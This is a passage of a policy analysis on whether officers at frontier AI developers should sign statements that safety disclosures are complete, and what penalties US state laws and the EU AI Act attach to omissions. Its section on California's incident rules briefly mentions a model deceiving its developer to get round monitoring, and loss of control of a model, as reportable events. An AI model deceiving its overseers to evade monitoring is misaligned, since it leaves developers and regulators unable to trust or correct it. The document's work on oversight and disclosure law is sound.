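# Signed attestations of complete disclosure by AI developers, and the penalties behind them

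## What it means to attest that a disclosure is complete

A completeness attestation is a signed statement that a disclosure contains everything a stated duty requires and omits nothing material. The person who signs it may be held personally responsible for it. American taxpayers sign a similar statement, under penalty of perjury, when they file a return. One proposal in AI governance would have a named officer at each company that builds the most capable AI models sign a statement that the company's safety disclosure is complete. More serious omissions would carry larger penalties.

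Several laws now require AI developers to publish or file information about the dangers of their models, but the officials who read it see mostly what the developers chose to include. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a plan for independent inspection of AI companies, that public information rarely lets an outsider tell whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings.

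AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the transparency law that California enacted that month, contains many of the terms used here. A frontier developer is a company that trains a foundation model (a general-purpose model built from broad data) using more than 10^26 computing operations. It must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, and the report is often part of a longer technical document called a system card. A critical safety incident is an event that a frontier AI law defines as such and requires the developer to report. California's definition includes losing control of a model when this causes death or bodily injury.

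### Ten tests, seven published

Suppose a frontier developer runs ten tests for dangerous capabilities on a new model, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The transparency report accurately describes seven of the tests and omits the other three. At the end, the company's head of safety signs a statement that the report gives the results of the company's dangerous-capability tests on this model and omits nothing material.

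Whether that sentence is false depends partly on what the other three tests found. A fact is material if it would change how a regulator or other intended reader judges the risk. If one missing test crashed halfway through because of a software fault, and another repeated an earlier test with the same result, leaving them out would not change that judgment. But if the model in the third test guided untrained volunteers through a step they could not manage alone in growing a pathogen, the omission is material and the signed sentence is false.

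The reason a result is missing also matters. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), who designed a scheme for passing safety information to governments and other developers, warn in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that developers may misreport by accident or on purpose, and that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some from testing rigorously. A signature does not deal equally well with these three failures.

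- **The developer knew.** The head of safety had read the pathogen result and left it out. An attestation covers this case squarely, because she has signed a statement that she knew to be false.
- **The developer's records were poor.** A contractor ran the test, the result stayed in a folder, and nobody told her. Here the outcome turns on the knowledge qualifier, the words that limit an attestation to what the signatory knows, or knows after reasonable inquiry. If she signed "to my knowledge", her statement is true. If she signed "to my knowledge after reasonable inquiry", it is true only if she asked the teams and contractors who might have held results. With no qualifier it is false however hard she looked.
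- **The developer avoided finding out.** Managers suspected that the pathogen test would go badly and never ran it. Every test that exists is in the report, so the attestation is true. Economists call this strategic ignorance: avoiding tests or records so that there is nothing to disclose.

The qualifier therefore determines who bears the risk of bad record-keeping. Under a bare "to my knowledge", an officer benefits from asking few questions, while an unqualified statement makes her answerable for colleagues she may never have met. Inquiry wording is a middle option that gives the company a reason to build a register of its tests. Kolt and colleagues expect a similar effect from legal sanctions for negligent as well as deliberate misreporting, though they argue this from incentives and do not test it.

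Whatever qualifier the attestation uses, a developer that avoided running a test can still truthfully sign it. To prevent this, either the underlying duty must require the test, or the signatory must attest to something more, for example that nobody at the company cancelled or narrowed a planned test to avoid its result. Otherwise, a heavier penalty for omitting results could give developers more reason to avoid producing them.

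### False statements, half-truths and silence

Lawyers sort deceptive disclosures by what the speaker said. If a developer writes that it ran seven tests when it did not, it makes a false statement. If it writes that its model passed two tests of biological risk but omits that the model failed a third, it tells a half-truth, which is a true statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. If it writes nothing about biological risk, it commits a pure omission, which is silence about a fact that doesn't make anything it did say misleading.

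AI developers can easily report half-truths because they can test a model before or after adding safeguards such as filters and refusal training. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that either set of results can mislead without the other. From the safeguarded version's results alone, a reader can learn little about what the model could do for someone who got round the safeguards. They examined leading developers' disclosures and found that companies rarely evaluated both versions. Much of the missing information therefore comes from tests that were never run, and an attestation that only promised to leave out no existing result would not supply it.

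American courts treat silence more leniently than half-truths, as a securities case involving Macquarie Infrastructure shows. The company owned a subsidiary that stored bulk liquids, including a heavy fuel oil containing about 3 per cent sulphur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a rule capping sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5 per cent by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for that oil was declining, and its share price fell by around 41 per cent.

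Moab Partners, an investor, sued Macquarie Infrastructure, relying on two rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets. Item 303 requires companies to describe known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their results. Rule 10b-5(b), a general rule against fraud, forbids untrue statements of material fact and the omission of facts needed to keep the "statements made" from being misleading. Moab argued that a breach of Item 303 was enough for a claim under Rule 10b-5(b). In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that a pure omission cannot support a claim under Rule 10b-5(b), even if another rule required the company to speak; the investor must point to a statement that the omission made misleading. Justice Sotomayor gave the example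 of a child who has eaten a whole cake. It is a pure omission if he keeps quiet and a half-truth if he tells his parents he had dessert.

Moab and the federal government argued that investors know what Item 303 demands, so they take any filing as an implied claim to contain all of it. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because it would erase the words "statements made" from the rule, which doesn't cover completeness that readers merely assume. If the filing had included a signed sentence saying that it contained everything Item 303 requires, that sentence would have been a statement, and silence about the sulphur cap would have made it untrue. An attestation can therefore turn silence into a false statement, because it gives a court or regulator a sentence to check against the facts.

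This analogy from securities law has limits. The case concerned private lawsuits by investors, and the justices expressly declined to decide what counts as a "statement made". They also noted that the SEC can enforce Item 303 itself, and that Congress had imposed liability in section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 for leaving required facts out of a registration statement. A legislature can therefore penalize omissions directly, without relying on a signature. Where it has done so, an attestation adds less, mainly a named person who has vouched for the document and evidence that someone at the company considered whether it was complete.

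The criminal law of false statements offers a second analogy, for half-truths. Patrick Thompson borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans. After the bank failed, he disputed his balance in a telephone call with the federal deposit insurer's loan servicer and mentioned only the first loan, of $110,000. A jury convicted him under a statute that forbids knowingly making "any false statement" to influence the insurer. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court vacated the judgment because the statute covers only false statements, and a misleading statement can be true. Thompson conceded, however, that the same words would have been false if he had been asked directly whether he had borrowed $269,000. The justices agreed that at least some context counts, and left the lower court to decide whether a jury could find his actual words false.

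In a completeness attestation, the developer answers that direct question, "is this everything?", in writing, so a prosecutor need not argue over what seven true test results implied. In the same opinion, the justices recalled an earlier ruling that this offence has no materiality requirement, because the statute does not mention one. A legislature that does not want omitting the crashed test in the example to be an offence should therefore write "material" into the law.

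### The width of the duty

An attestation of completeness covers only what the developer has a duty to disclose. California's law requires a large frontier developer, one with annual revenues above $500 million, to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, but only those it carried out under its own safety framework, which the developer writes itself. If the three unpublished tests were exploratory work by a research team outside the framework, the head of safety could truthfully sign that the report contains every assessment the law requires. She could do the same if the tests concerned lesser harms, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold need publish only basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and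 intended uses, so it could leave out all ten tests and still truthfully attest to completeness.

An analysis for a California Assembly committee noted this narrowness while the bill was before the legislature. It said that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and asks developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

A disclosure can also be complete without being fully public. According to the copy of the law in AGORA, developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Unlike an omission, a marked redaction lets readers see that something is missing. An officer could honestly attest that a heavily redacted report is complete if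 the redactions met those conditions.

### How sanctions escalate

Escalating sanctions are penalties that rise with repetition, duration, seriousness or intent. For the developer in the example, a second incomplete report might cost more than the first. A daily fine might accumulate until the company publishes the missing result, or the law might set a higher fine for a hidden pathogen test than for a minor gap. The largest increase is usually for intent, from a civil penalty for carelessness to a criminal charge for an officer who knowingly signed a false statement. A law can combine these scales, and it can also offer self-reporting credit, a lower penalty for a company that reveals and corrects its own omission. The effect of all these penalties depends on the detection probability, the chance that someone finds and proves the omission, so even a severe penalty may change little if nobody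 expects to face it.

The best-known theory of escalation comes from Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which argues that regulators do best by combining persuasion and sanctions. It arranges the regulator's options as an enforcement pyramid, with conversation and advice at the base and coercion at the top. The regulator starts at the base and climbs only when the milder measure has failed. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement*, a later article on how society reacts to such enforcement, describes the model as arguably the most influential of recent years. In *Responsive regulation*, a summary on his website, John Braithwaite explains that the top matters even if regulators seldom use it, because companies that know the regulator can escalate have a motive to solve problems cooperatively at the base. Valerie Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*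 (2007) recommends that the regulator step back down once it gets cooperation.

For the missing tests, the pyramid might begin with a letter asking for the three results. If the developer refused, the next steps would be a formal order to correct the report, then a public finding and a fine, and finally a prosecution or a ban on the officer signing further reports. Under a fixed statutory tariff, by contrast, the offence determines the penalty, even if the company has since become willing to put matters right. A law that imposed a heavy personal penalty for the first incomplete attestation would skip the base of the pyramid.

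The model is difficult to apply to hidden information. Braithwaite's examples include Australian nursing homes in the 1980s, where an inspector could return and see whether conditions had improved. A regulator who tries to persuade a developer to report fully cannot see whether persuasion worked, because an unreported test leaves no trace in the next report. Braithwaite holds that regulation needs third parties to keep money from capturing and corrupting it. In AI, that third party could be an independent verifier, an outside auditor or evaluator that checks a developer's disclosures.

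### Audits, certificates and promises

Standards bodies use "attestation" more broadly than the term "completeness attestation" suggests. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure project, reproduces the 2020 definition of the International Organization for Standardization, in which someone decides that a thing has been shown to meet stated requirements and issues a statement saying so. In the 2004 definition, which Electropedia's *attestation* (2013) preserves with small changes, the decision follows a review. The older wording suits disclosure better, since an officer who reviews nothing before signing offers little assurance. Both versions include a note that an attestation does not by itself give a legal guarantee, so any penalty has to come from a law or contract.

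The same vocabulary separates attestations by who makes them. A company that vouches for itself makes a first-party attestation, or declaration, and a completeness attestation belongs here. Certification, according to IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), a page from what was then the worldwide association of accreditation bodies, is third-party attestation about products, processes, systems or persons. A product certificate for an AI model would thus carry an outsider's judgment that the model met some standard. The head of safety who signs for completeness does not vouch for the model's safety at all: a report can be complete and describe a dangerous product. (American securities lawyers blur the terms, because they call the statements that executives sign about their own company's reports "certifications".)

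In an audit, an outsider gathers evidence. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. They grade audits of frontier developers into four assurance levels. Auditors at the lower levels rely more heavily on information from the company, and only an auditor at the highest level can rule out materially significant deception. In January 2026 they judged that the two upper levels were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. If a company ran ten tests and disclosed seven results, an auditor at the lower levels might have no independent way to learn of the other three. An attestation would not reveal them either, but it establishes who is responsible if they come to light later.

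An attestation of complete disclosure describes a document that already exists, so an investigator can check it against the company's records as they stood when the officer signed. If a developer instead promises to publish all its test results and later changes its mind, it has broken a commitment, but the promise may have been sincere when made.

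## What AI laws require developers to disclose, and what they penalise

California's Senate Bill 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest AI models to write and follow a safety protocol and to assess whether their models could cause critical harm. Early versions would also have required the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify compliance each year under penalty of perjury.

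Perjury in California carries up to four years in prison. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator objected that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. Wiener answered that perjury requires a deliberate lie, so an honest mistake would not qualify. His answer slightly understated the risk. The state's penal code treats an unqualified statement that the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to one she knows to be false, so an officer who signed without checking would have risked a perjury charge.

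In August 2024 Wiener removed the perjury clause. The amended bill required an annual "statement of compliance", signed at the same level, and relied on civil penalties alone. Both houses passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. In his veto message he criticised the bill for singling out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, but he did not object to the signature requirement.

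Neither version was strictly an attestation of complete disclosure, because the officer would have vouched for the company's compliance with the bill rather than the contents of a particular disclosure.

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and their June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53, the law now in force. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing shortly before the bill became law, calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and lists the concessions its backers made to opponents. The backers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements a developer makes reasonably and in good faith. They dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, took assessments of models in internal use out of public view, and raised the revenue threshold for the heavier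 duties from $100 million to $500 million. The enacted law doesn't require any officer's signature.

### Which omissions California penalises

California can fine a large frontier developer for failing to publish or transmit a compliant document, making a materially false or misleading statement, failing to report a critical safety incident, or failing to comply with its own safety framework (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, reproduced by Public.Law). The state can penalise an omission under this law only if it amounts to one of these violations.

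If the developer in the earlier example ran its unpublished pathogen test under its framework, the transparency report had to summarise the test and its result, and a report that omitted them would not comply. The penalty clause sets no mental state for this failure, and the good-faith exception covers only the ban on false statements. On the wording of the statute, a developer could not excuse an incomplete report by showing that a contractor's result had sat unnoticed in a folder, although the severity of the violation affects the size of the penalty. California therefore already penalises the mere omission of content on the statutory list, even when it is unknowing, so an attestation would add less for that content.

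However, the duty is only to summarise, and a summary can leave out a result. The developer might write that it assessed biological risk and judged the model suitable for release with safeguards, which could be true even after the pathogen test. The ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk is more useful here. Unlike the federal statute in the *Thompson* case, it expressly covers half-truths, but it applies only if the developer has made a statement. A court that followed the reasoning in *Macquarie* would look for a statement that the omission made misleading, and might find none if the report did not discuss biological risk at all.

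This ban exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. An honest but careless head of safety meets the first condition but may well fail the second. In practice the exception resembles a knowledge qualifier with a duty of inquiry, except that nobody has to inquire before publication, and the conditions are considered only after the state has accused the company.

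A different weakness of the required safety framework is that the law sets no level of detail for it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including dangerous-capability thresholds, the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters a model learns in training) and the use of outside evaluators. Omitting any of the ten would make the framework deficient, but covering one in a single vague sentence might be enough.

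Disclosures can also become outdated. A transparency report is due by the time a model is deployed. The copy of the law in AGORA doesn't require the developer to revise that report if a test a month later shows the model to be more dangerous, unless the developer also releases a substantially modified version. Within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, the developer must give California's Office of Emergency Services the date, a short and plain description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. If the developer learns more afterwards, it "may" file an amended report but doesn't have to.

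Most near misses are not reportable, because the legislature narrowed several categories of incident to events that cause harm. Stolen model weights and loss of control, for example, count only when someone dies or is injured. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring. This can count before anyone is hurt, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

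A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies. A developer that has made no such assessment has nothing to summarise. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests.

The duty to follow the framework partly closes this last gap, and it is California's best safeguard against strategic ignorance. If a company promises in its framework to run a pathogen test on every new model, and managers skip the test because they expect a bad result, the state can fine the company for failing to comply with its framework. A developer can weaken this safeguard, though, by promising fewer tests, or by amending the framework and publishing the change with a justification within 30 days.

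### Who pays, and how much

The law bans all frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but its civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

Only the Attorney General can sue under the statute, which caps penalties for large developers at $1 million per violation, with no increase for a second offence. The cap is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. The statute does not define a violation, so a report that omits three tests could count as one violation or three.

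The law also requires a large developer to run an anonymous internal channel through which safety staff can report dangers or breaches of the law. At least once a quarter, the developer must share those reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. If an employee had used the channel to report the missing pathogen result, an officer who signed "to my knowledge" would struggle to claim not to have known about it. Late amendments removed contractors, such as the one who ran the test in the earlier example, from the law's whistleblower protections.

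### New York's higher penalty for repetition

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would rewrite it. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), she signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Amendments to New York's RAISE Act cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for a later one. Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422 (Violations)* (2026) preserves the earlier text. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives the final version, from the amending bill, Assembly Bill 9449. The bill's penalty clauses match the enacted code in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*.

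Lawmakers also seem to have changed how the Act treats omissions. Before the amendment passed, Jones Walker, a law firm, summarised the Act as banning knowingly false statements or omissions. The amended clause mentions neither knowledge nor omissions. It copies California's ban on materially false or misleading statements, together with the good-faith exception. The Attorney General therefore no longer has to prove that the company knew its statement was false. But the clause no longer covers a developer that says nothing, and the state would have to show that the silence left a required document non-compliant.

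Most of New York's other duties follow California's closely, and the differences mostly favour fuller disclosure. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each of the ten matters, so a single vague sentence is riskier in New York. A developer that wants to report on internal use less often than quarterly needs the state's agreement. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning facts that would support a reasonable belief that one has. Because of the second trigger, a company cannot delay the deadline by putting off its formal conclusion. Amended incident reports are optional, as in California.

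New York's only escalation for repeated safety disclosure violations is to triple the cap to $3 million, which is still small relative to the revenues of the companies concerned. The law does not specify whether a "subsequent violation" must resemble the first, or whether the state must have penalised the first before the higher cap applies. A developer that misdescribed one model's risks in March and filed a late incident report in October might face the $3 million cap for the late report.

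New York also requires large frontier developers to have a separate, current disclosure statement on file before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the statement gives the company's names, addresses, major owners and three points of contact. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership or the information materially changes. After notice and a hearing, the state office can charge $1,000 for each day that a company fails to file or fails to correct false information.

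That charge would take 1,000 days to reach $1 million. Daily charges are a suitable penalty for concealment because the total keeps rising until the company corrects the record. But New York applies them to facts about corporate identity, which other records can often confirm, and leaves safety results to the per-violation caps. A company could therefore be charged daily for an error in its address but not for a missing pathogen result.

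The Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust office (DIGIT) runs the scheme. It is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks and insurers. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), a news report, says that the state opened the registration portal on 10 November 2026 and that a spokeswoman gave no details of how it would act against companies that fail to register. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

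### Illinois adds an outside audit

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. According to National Law Review (2026), the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of the main duties begin a year later. Large frontier developers will have to publish frameworks and transparency reports, and will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The penalties match New York's: up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and $1,000 a day for failing to register or correct false registration details.

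Illinois also bans materially false or misleading statements, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A developer that stays silent can therefore defend itself there much as it could in California or New York. Illinois adds a compulsory annual audit by an independent third party, with a separate penalty for failing to obtain one. From 2028, the auditor will examine whether the company substantially complies with the Act and whether its internal controls work, and will report on its compliance. However, no company officer seems to have to vouch for the company's disclosures.

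### Incomplete answers under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act explicitly makes it an offence to supply incomplete information. Providers of general-purpose AI models, roughly what the American statutes call foundation models, must keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission on request. Providers whose models pose systemic risk must also test them for dangerous behaviour and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

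Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from these providers. In each request it must state the legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". Under Article 101 the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently supplying such information. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

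The negligence standard would cover the contractor's forgotten result if a competent company would have found it, but not if reasonable record-keeping could have missed it. The European rule therefore falls between California's two routes. One specifies no mental state for missing content, and the other exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

Whether the Commission can fine a provider for an incomplete reply depends on what it asked for. If it asks for every biological-risk test on a model, a reply that omits the pathogen result is incomplete. If it asks only for tests that the provider conducted under its own framework, and the pathogen test was exploratory research, the reply may be complete without it. An Article 91 request resembles the direct question about his loans that Patrick Thompson never had to answer, because an official must know enough to ask it. A company also has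 an incentive to read a loosely worded request narrowly.

A second provision, Article 99(5), penalises companies that give incorrect, incomplete or misleading information when answering requests from national authorities or notified bodies, the organisations that assess whether certain high-risk AI systems meet the Act's requirements. The fine can be up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms. When setting the amount, the authorities consider whether the violation was intentional or negligent, how serious it was and how long it lasted.

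Under Article 91, the people authorised by law or by a company's statutes to represent it supply the information on its behalf. Its lawyers may also do so, but the company remains fully responsible if the answer is incomplete. The provider pays any fine. The Act does not require whoever sends the answer to certify that they searched for everything.

### How far state duties yield to federal law

Congress could change all of the American duties. Mondaq's summary describes New York's RAISE Act as in tension with the Trump administration's efforts to replace differing state rules with federal AI legislation. Jones Walker notes that Hochul signed the act only days after President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation. California's law does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

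Both states also let developers follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of the state's, provided that the state has designated the federal rules as at least substantially equivalent. New York requires developers that do so to send its own office a copy of each federal report when they file it. California has no such requirement, so its officials might learn of an incident only if the federal government told them.

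### Who has to sign

The table sets the enacted provisions beside the certification that California abandoned.

| Provision | Duty | Signatory | Mental state | Maximum penalty | Escalation | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 before August 2024 (never law) | Annual certification of compliance | Chief technology officer or more senior | Knowing falsehood, or an unqualified statement without knowledge | Four years in prison for perjury | None for repetition | Public prosecutors |
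| California SB 53 | Framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, incident reports | None | None stated for missing content; reasonable good-faith statements exempt | $1 million per violation | Severity | Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act, safety disclosures | As in California, with more detail and faster incident reports | None | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million | Repetition and severity | Attorney General |
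| New York RAISE Act, disclosure statement | Company names, addresses, owners and contacts | None in the statute; DIGIT sets the form | None stated | $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid assessment | Duration | DIGIT |
| Illinois Act | Similar to New York, plus an annual audit | None in National Law Review's summary | Reasonable good-faith statements exempt | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for registration failures | Repetition; duration for registration | Attorney General; state emergency agency for registration |
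| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Answers to Commission requests | None; authorised representatives reply | Intent or negligence | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Gravity and duration | European Commission |
| EU AI Act, Article 99(5) | Answers to national authorities and notified bodies | None | Weighed in setting the fine | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million | Gravity and duration | Mainly national authorities |

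The California, New York and EU statutes do not require an officer to sign a statement that a safety disclosure is complete. They penalise the company, and set no fine for an individual officer who approves an incomplete safety report. National Law Review's account of the Illinois Act does not mention a signing requirement either.

The closest thing to a signature is a step in New York's registration. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a compliance guide, says a large developer's portal users must confirm they have authority to act for the company. Someone can truthfully confirm that without having read any test results. The first contact named in the disclosure statement must receive the state's inquiries but does not have to vouch for the answers.

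California's current law has no comparable opening. It requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year, and to deliver its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether outsiders could verify who falls within those definitions. The statute does not require it to propose new duties or penalties, so adding an officer's signature would probably take another bill.

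In New York, regulators may be able to add a signed attestation themselves. The statute leaves the form and content of the disclosure statement to DIGIT, which could include a signed declaration. The office may also adopt rules to implement the Act and consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. National Law Review's guide describes a portal and guidance on quarterly filing deadlines, but no formal regulation. If DIGIT did require an attestation, developers might argue that a power to require more reporting does not extend to making an officer certify the reports. However, the Department of Financial Services already requires signed certifications under its cybersecurity regulation. Each year, the financial companies it supervises must either certify that they materially complied or acknowledge that they did not, and both the highest-ranking executive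 and the chief information security officer must sign.

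## What economic theory predicts

A fine deters an omission if the developer expects to lose more by omitting than it gains. Economists usually start from Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, which treats breaking the law as an ordinary choice. In his model, people offend when offending offers them more, on average, than anything else they could do with their time and money. Becker assumes that offenders keep the gain even if the state catches them. For a company that weighs only average outcomes, omission therefore stops paying when

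detection probability × penalty > gain from omitting.

### How likely detection must be

Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion would gain $10 million by leaving results out of a transparency report, perhaps because a large customer would otherwise delay a contract. Dividing the gain by the penalty gives the break-even detection probability, above which the omission loses money on average. The table shows this probability for the maximum fines under several rules.

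| Rule | Maximum penalty | Break-even detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million for the whole report | $1 million | None: omission pays even if detection is certain |
| $3 million for the whole report, as a later violation | $3 million | None |
| $1 million for each of 80 omitted items | $80 million | 12.5% |
| $1 million for the first item and $3 million for each of the other 79 | $238 million | 4.2% |
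| 3% of turnover | $600 million | 1.7% |

Under the American caps, the result depends mostly on how a court counts violations. If the whole report is one violation, the developer pays $1 million and keeps $10 million, so better detection would not deter it. New York's higher rate for later violations doesn't change this, because $3 million is also less than the gain. If each missing item is a separate violation, the $1 million cap deters the developer once the chance of detection reaches one in eight. The higher rate then matters too, if a court would treat the second item in a single report as a "subsequent violation".

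Counting by item punishes thin reports more reliably than it punishes the single omission a regulator would most want to know about. Suppose that 79 of the 80 items are harmless and the eightieth is the pathogen result, which accounts for the whole $10 million. The developer can publish the 79, omit the pathogen result, and again face a maximum fine of $1 million.

The figures are also sensitive to the assumed gain. The $10 million assumed here is less than five hours' turnover for this company. If hiding the result brought a major launch forward by a month and was worth $500 million, even the European maximum would deter only above a detection probability of 83 per cent. Being caught can also bring losses beyond the fine. If exposure lost the developer $50 million in contracts, the break-even detection probability under a single $1 million fine would be about 20 per cent. If instead a court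 could take back the $10 million as well as imposing the fine, it would be about 91 per cent, which is high but no longer impossible.

Becker finds that when offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to detect violations very rarely and fine them very heavily, because detection is expensive and raising a fine costs the state almost nothing. A low statutory cap on fines rules that policy out. Legislators who keep the cap must rely on frequent detection, on consequences other than the fine, or on counting violations generously so that the fines add up.

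### Penalties that rise with repetition

*Regulatory dealing*, an article on environmental enforcement, describes a puzzle in which firms comply much of the time even though the US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursues the violations it observes and the expected penalty is small compared with the cost of complying.

*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) describes and tests a model that Winston Harrington proposed in 1988. In the model, the regulator sorts firms into a lenient group and a strict group, with different inspection rates and fines. It can move a firm to the strict group if inspectors catch it breaking the rules, and move it back if they later find it complying. The threat of being moved to the strict group adds to the deterrent effect of the fine. A regulator with limited penalties can therefore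 get more compliance by concentrating inspections on firms with a bad record than by treating all firms alike.

Under a disclosure law, the strict group might be developers that must accept regular outside audits. Suppose the audits cost $4 million a year for five years. Being caught once then costs the developer $21 million instead of $1 million, so an omission that gains it $10 million stops being profitable when the probability of detection reaches 48 per cent. That threshold is still high, but the $1 million fine alone would not deter the omission even if detection were certain. The audits also make the next omission easier to find.

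New York's scheme raises the fine for a later violation but not the chance of detecting it, and it has little effect on a first omission. Suppose a developer plans to omit something from each of its next ten reports and thinks the chance of detection is 10 per cent each time. Once the state has caught it, each later fine is $2 million higher. On average, the state would catch it only about 0.35 more times after the first, so the higher rate adds roughly $700,000 to its expected fines over all ten reports. The higher rate adds nothing for a developer with only one result worth hiding.

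A higher penalty for repeat offences adds little deterrence if the first penalty already outweighs the gain from the offence. The case for it is strongest where the first penalty is too low, or where a regulator wants to be lenient with honest mistakes and treats a second offence as evidence that the first was not an honest mistake.

Harrington's result depends on the strong assumptions that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, shows that the result may not hold when the regulator lacks that information. An AI regulator would rarely know what a full report would cost a developer, because the cost depends on the finding the developer has left out. In Cason and Gangadharan's laboratory experiment, participants changed their behaviour less sharply than the model predicts, which the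 two economists attribute to people's limited ability to calculate the best choice.

*Regulatory dealing* offers a different explanation of the puzzle. An agency may tolerate violations in one area to get better compliance in another. For example, an AI regulator could overlook a slightly late incident report from a developer that had been candid about its test results. A fixed penalty for every violation would make such bargains harder.

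### A lower penalty for owning up

Kaplow and Shavell (1994) add self-reporting to the model in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. In their analysis, the state saves the cost of finding people who come forward, and those people bear less risk because they face a certain sanction instead of an uncertain one.

The discount for confessing has to be based on the expected fine. If the penalty for a hidden omission is $600 million and the chance of detection is 5 per cent, the developer expects to lose $30 million by staying silent, so it will prefer to confess if confessing costs $29 million. This hardly weakens deterrence, since $29 million still exceeds the $10 million gained from the omission. But if confessing cost only $6 million, the developer could omit the result, collect the $10 million, confess, and finish $4 million ahead. The reduced penalty should therefore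 be lower than the expected fine for staying silent but higher than what the developer has gained by the time it confesses.

No such penalty exists under a single $1 million fine. At the same 5 per cent chance of detection, a developer that stays silent would pay $50,000 on average. It would therefore confess only if the penalty for confessing were below $50,000, which would let it keep nearly all of the gain.

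Daily fines may also give a developer a reason to keep hiding an omission, because after a year of silence it would owe a large sum. A credit that cancels most of the accumulated fines for developers that confess would restore the incentive to do so. The policy would also have to protect the signatory, because a head of safety who discovers that her signed statement was false will hesitate to report it if doing so reduces the company's fines but leaves her facing a criminal charge.

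### When silence gives the developer away

Fines may be unnecessary if readers treat silence as an admission. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 how this could happen, a finding known as the unravelling result. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) summarises the logic: as long as the law stops sellers from lying, those with better products will make true statements that sellers of worse products cannot copy.

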